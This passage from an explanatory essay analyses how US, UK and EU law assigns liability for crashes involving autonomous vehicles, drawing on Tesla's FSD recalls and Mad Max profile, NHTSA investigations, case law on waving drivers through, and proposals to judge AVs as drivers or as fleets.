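Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and that chief executive Elon Musk said "there were no safety issues". US law requires a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk, even if nobody has been hurt, whereas someone suing for damages has to show that the defect hurt them.

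Tesla recalled FSD again in February 2023, this time in 362,758 cars. The cars could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely, or break speed limits, according to Fortune (2023).

In October 2025, Tesla removed the setting that let owners choose how far above the speed limit FSD would drive. It now offers five profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. The profile also affects how often the car overtakes and changes lanes, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). Tesla promised in its release notes that Mad Max would bring "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, Electrek reported.

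Even the milder profiles can break the law. When a journalist tested them for LarrysWorld's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, only Sloth kept to the speed limit. In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026), editor Fred Lambert describes a car on Standard reaching 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in Quebec. Lambert used to cap FSD at 15 km/h above the limit, which would have kept the car to about 65. He accepts that he has to pay the ticket, but wants the old setting back. In August 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, ruled that out, calling the setting an "anti-pattern". Tesla is instead training FSD to match the preferences of the people in the car, according to IT之家, and doesn't seem to be considering those of other road users.

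NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD shortly before Mad Max appeared. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and cites 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the incidents involved red lights or driving in the wrong lane. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that when journalists asked about Mad Max, the agency said it was seeking information from Tesla and that the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law.

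In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 mandatory crash reports from companies, and 4 media reports. It asked how FSD responds to traffic signals, lane markings and railway crossings, what warnings FSD gives, and whether an attentive driver could have stepped in. The letter doesn't mention Mad Max or list speeding as a violation.

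Tesla asked for more time on some questions. In January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 February. Electrek reported that the investigation was still open in March, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a result since.

Suppose the merging car in the earlier example was a Tesla using its Mad Max profile. The owner chose that profile and failed to stop the merge, so the driver behind would probably sue the owner first. But Tesla could still be liable. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, even though the driver had been pressing the accelerator. A claimant could argue that Tesla designed the profile to merge into gaps a careful driver would refuse, and gave the owner too little warning to intervene.

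Tesla's robotaxis have no driver to share the blame. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition claiming that they speed in school zones. The evidence is thin. The petition links to three social media videos, and NHTSA counts four incidents and no crashes, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). The agency estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

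### When a yielding car causes the crash

On the yielding setting, the AV doesn't take the gap. It stops at the end of its lane, and the driver behind runs into it. Drivers have to leave enough room to stop, so courts usually start by assuming the rear driver was at fault.

The AV can still share the blame. California prohibits drivers from blocking the normal flow of traffic by stopping or driving too slowly, unless safety or another law requires it. Drivers must also signal before slowing suddenly if they have the chance, which brake lights normally do for them. It is easy to justify stopping where the lane ends if there is no gap, but not 50 metres earlier, while the lane is still open and there is room to merge.

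California divides damages according to fault. If a jury decided that the AV was 20% to blame, the driver who hit it could recover 20% of their losses. This reduces the legal cost of being too passive. Suppose the company pays 90% of the harm from crashes while merging and 20% of the harm from rear-end crashes while waiting. For the million merges in the earlier table, it would pay:

| Setting | Total crashes | Cost of crashes to everyone | Company pays |
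|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 7 | $350,000 | $280,000 |
| Moderate | 4 | $200,000 | $110,000 |
| Yielding | 8 | $400,000 | $115,000 |

The yielding setting causes twice as many crashes as the moderate one but costs the company only $5,000 more. People delayed by an AV usually can't sue for the lost time. Liability therefore gives companies a strong reason to avoid pushing in but little reason to avoid hanging back, so any further reason has to come from their customers' impatience.

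A car can also cause a crash by giving way. Suppose an AV stops in the through lane to let a human driver in. The driver crosses in front of it and is hit by a car in the next lane. American courts have decided many similar cases, usually involving a driver who waved the other driver through.

In *Sweet v. Ringwelski* (1961), a driver waved a child across a road, and another vehicle hit the child. Michigan's supreme court held that a jury could find the waving driver negligent, because the child might reasonably have taken the wave to mean it was safe to cross. But in *Peka v. Boose* (1988), a Michigan appeals court rejected a claim against someone who had waved an adult driver through a left turn. It reasoned that the wave meant only "I'll let you go", and the turning driver still had to check the other lanes. In *Gilmer v. Ellington* (2008), a California appeals court similarly found that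 a driver who held back to let an oncoming car turn left owed no duty to another road user who then collided with the turning car.

An AV that simply stops should be in a stronger legal position than any of these drivers. Stopping shows that the AV isn't about to move, but gives no information about the next lane. It might also have stopped for a reason unrelated to the other driver.

An external display that signals people to cross could weaken that defence, because it is close to a driver's wave. A display showing only that the AV has detected someone gives less assurance. The AV's sensors could also weaken the defence, because they face in every direction, while courts know that a human driver who waves often can't see what is coming in the next lane. If an AV's recordings show that it was tracking a fast-approaching car when it stopped to let someone cross, a claimant will ask why it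 didn't move on, sound its horn or flash its lights.

At a crosswalk in California, the overtaking driver would carry most of the blame, because drivers may not pass a car that has stopped there for a pedestrian. Away from crosswalks, an AV could reduce the danger by stopping for people only when the lanes beyond it are clear, though this would sometimes make it look rude.

### What a robotaxi company owes its passengers

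Passengers may also get hurt in the merge crash. Section 2100 of California's Civil Code requires anyone who carries people for payment to use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety. The company owes other road users, including the driver behind, only ordinary care.

This higher duty seems likely to cover robotaxis, although no appeals court appears to have ruled on the question. In *Gomez v. Superior Court* (2005), California's supreme court applied section 2100 to a ride at Disneyland, so a carrier doesn't have to run a conventional transport service. In *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012), the same court refused to apply the section to bumper cars, because the riders steer them. Robotaxi passengers have less control than taxi passengers, who can ask the driver to slow down. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber have argued that they only connect passengers with independent drivers. Waymo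 would struggle to argue this, because it owns its cars and wrote their software.

A carrier must do everything reasonably possible and practical for its kind of business to keep passengers safe, but it doesn't guarantee that they will arrive unhurt. Section 2104 of the same code also requires carriers to travel at a reasonable speed and without unreasonable delay, so an operator whose robotaxi waited for an empty road before merging wouldn't be meeting its full duty.

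The higher duty gives a company some reason to favour its passengers. Suppose injured passengers win 90% of their claims, injured outsiders win 60%, and each injury is worth $100,000. The company then expects to pay $90,000 for a passenger's injury and $60,000 for an outsider's. If it wanted only to minimise these payments, it would count a passenger's safety 1.5 times as much as an outsider's.

That is a modest bias. In the earlier example of passing a cyclist, the car would give the cyclist less room only if its passenger counted more than about 3.4 times as much as the cyclist. Cyclists and pedestrians also tend to suffer worse injuries, which cost the company more. And the duty to passengers under section 2100 is no defence against anyone else's claim, so the company couldn't use it to excuse an AV that carelessly swerved into a cyclist to spare its passenger a bump.

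### Official standards for driving style

Lawsuits come after injuries, so they don't address most pushy driving, which injures no one. Until recently, California police also had no way to ticket a car without a driver.

Since 1 July 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 has allowed an officer who sees an AV break a traffic law to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice doesn't carry a fine, but the department controls the company's permit. Officers could issue notices to AVs that block traffic as well as to those that push in. They are probably more likely to spot an illegal U-turn than a car that waits too long to merge, so the number of notices will underrepresent overly cautious driving.

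Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles designed to make AVs at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised AV drives, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation.

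Driving examiners can fail people for undue hesitation as well as for forcing their way in, so a careful and competent driver does neither, but that leaves a wide range in between. How assertively such a driver merges will depend largely on the safety principles. In the summer of 2025 the government asked for evidence on what they should contain, and it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

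The careful-and-competent standard governs which AVs may use the road, but a separate Act of 2018 covers compensation in Britain. When an AV causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. In the merge crash, the driver behind would still have to show that the AV caused the collision, and would get less if their own late braking contributed.

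The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects it introduces through updates. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, and anyone it injures can claim, whether or not they bought it.

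The biggest change for the driver behind is probably access to evidence. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant material, which might include its tests of other merge settings. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one seems likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. Releasing a better setting later doesn't by itself make the old one defective. The directive covers injury and property damage but not lost time, so, like American law, it doesn't help people whom a car only delays.

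### Judging the driver or the fleet

The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman want courts to judge AVs mainly as drivers. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose a legal category of "computer driver", so that people can sue an AV's manufacturer for careless driving. The manufacturer could argue, as human drivers do now, that the other driver was careless too. States would keep regulating driving, and the federal government would keep regulating vehicles.

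In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen explain that under their test, an AV is negligent if it takes less care than an attentive, unimpaired human driver would in similar circumstances. The driver behind in the merge crash would have to prove only that such a human driver would have refused the gap, and wouldn't need to examine the AV's planner or propose a better one.

Most crashes are fairly small. If a driver lost $30,000 and an expert charged $100,000 to analyse the car's planning software, a design claim wouldn't be worth bringing. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) argues that negligence is a better fit for everyday crashes and that product liability should keep its more usual role.

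The best objection to this test is that it is applied to one merge at a time. A careful person might occasionally take a slightly short gap. A fleet on the assertive setting takes such gaps every day, and six of its million merges end in a crash. If each of the six looks like something a careful driver might have done, all six injured drivers lose their cases, although the moderate setting would have prevented four of the crashes. The test requires only human care, even though the company could have known far more than any human driver about the results of its choice.

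Other tort scholars would judge the whole fleet instead. Under one version, a manufacturer has designed its AVs safely enough if testing before they go on sale shows them to be at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It also has to warn buyers about the remaining risk, for example by publishing what it would cost to insure the car. The manufacturer stays liable for malfunctions, but not for every crash in which the software worked as intended. This gives companies a clear target and rewards them for reducing crashes overall.

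A fleet can be safer than human drivers overall but more dangerous in a particular manoeuvre. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 10 of them while merging, and an AV fleet has 40 over the same distance, 30 of them while merging. The fleet passes because it is 2.5 times as safe overall, even though it is three times as dangerous in a merge. The fleet approach partly addresses this by also letting people sue a manufacturer that treats its customers and bystanders unequally. That would cover a company whose cars push in at other people's expense, but not one whose bad merges endanger its passengers just as much.

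Koopman and Widen's proposal is easier to fix because it leaves product liability available, so a claimant with a serious injury could still compare the assertive setting with the moderate one. In another paper, Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptably safe AV must meet several criteria at once, including being safer on balance, not driving negligently and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. The fleet approach could adopt a separate target for each manoeuvre, but companies and claimants would then have to argue about what counts as a manoeuvre, and the approach would lose much of the certainty that makes it attractive.
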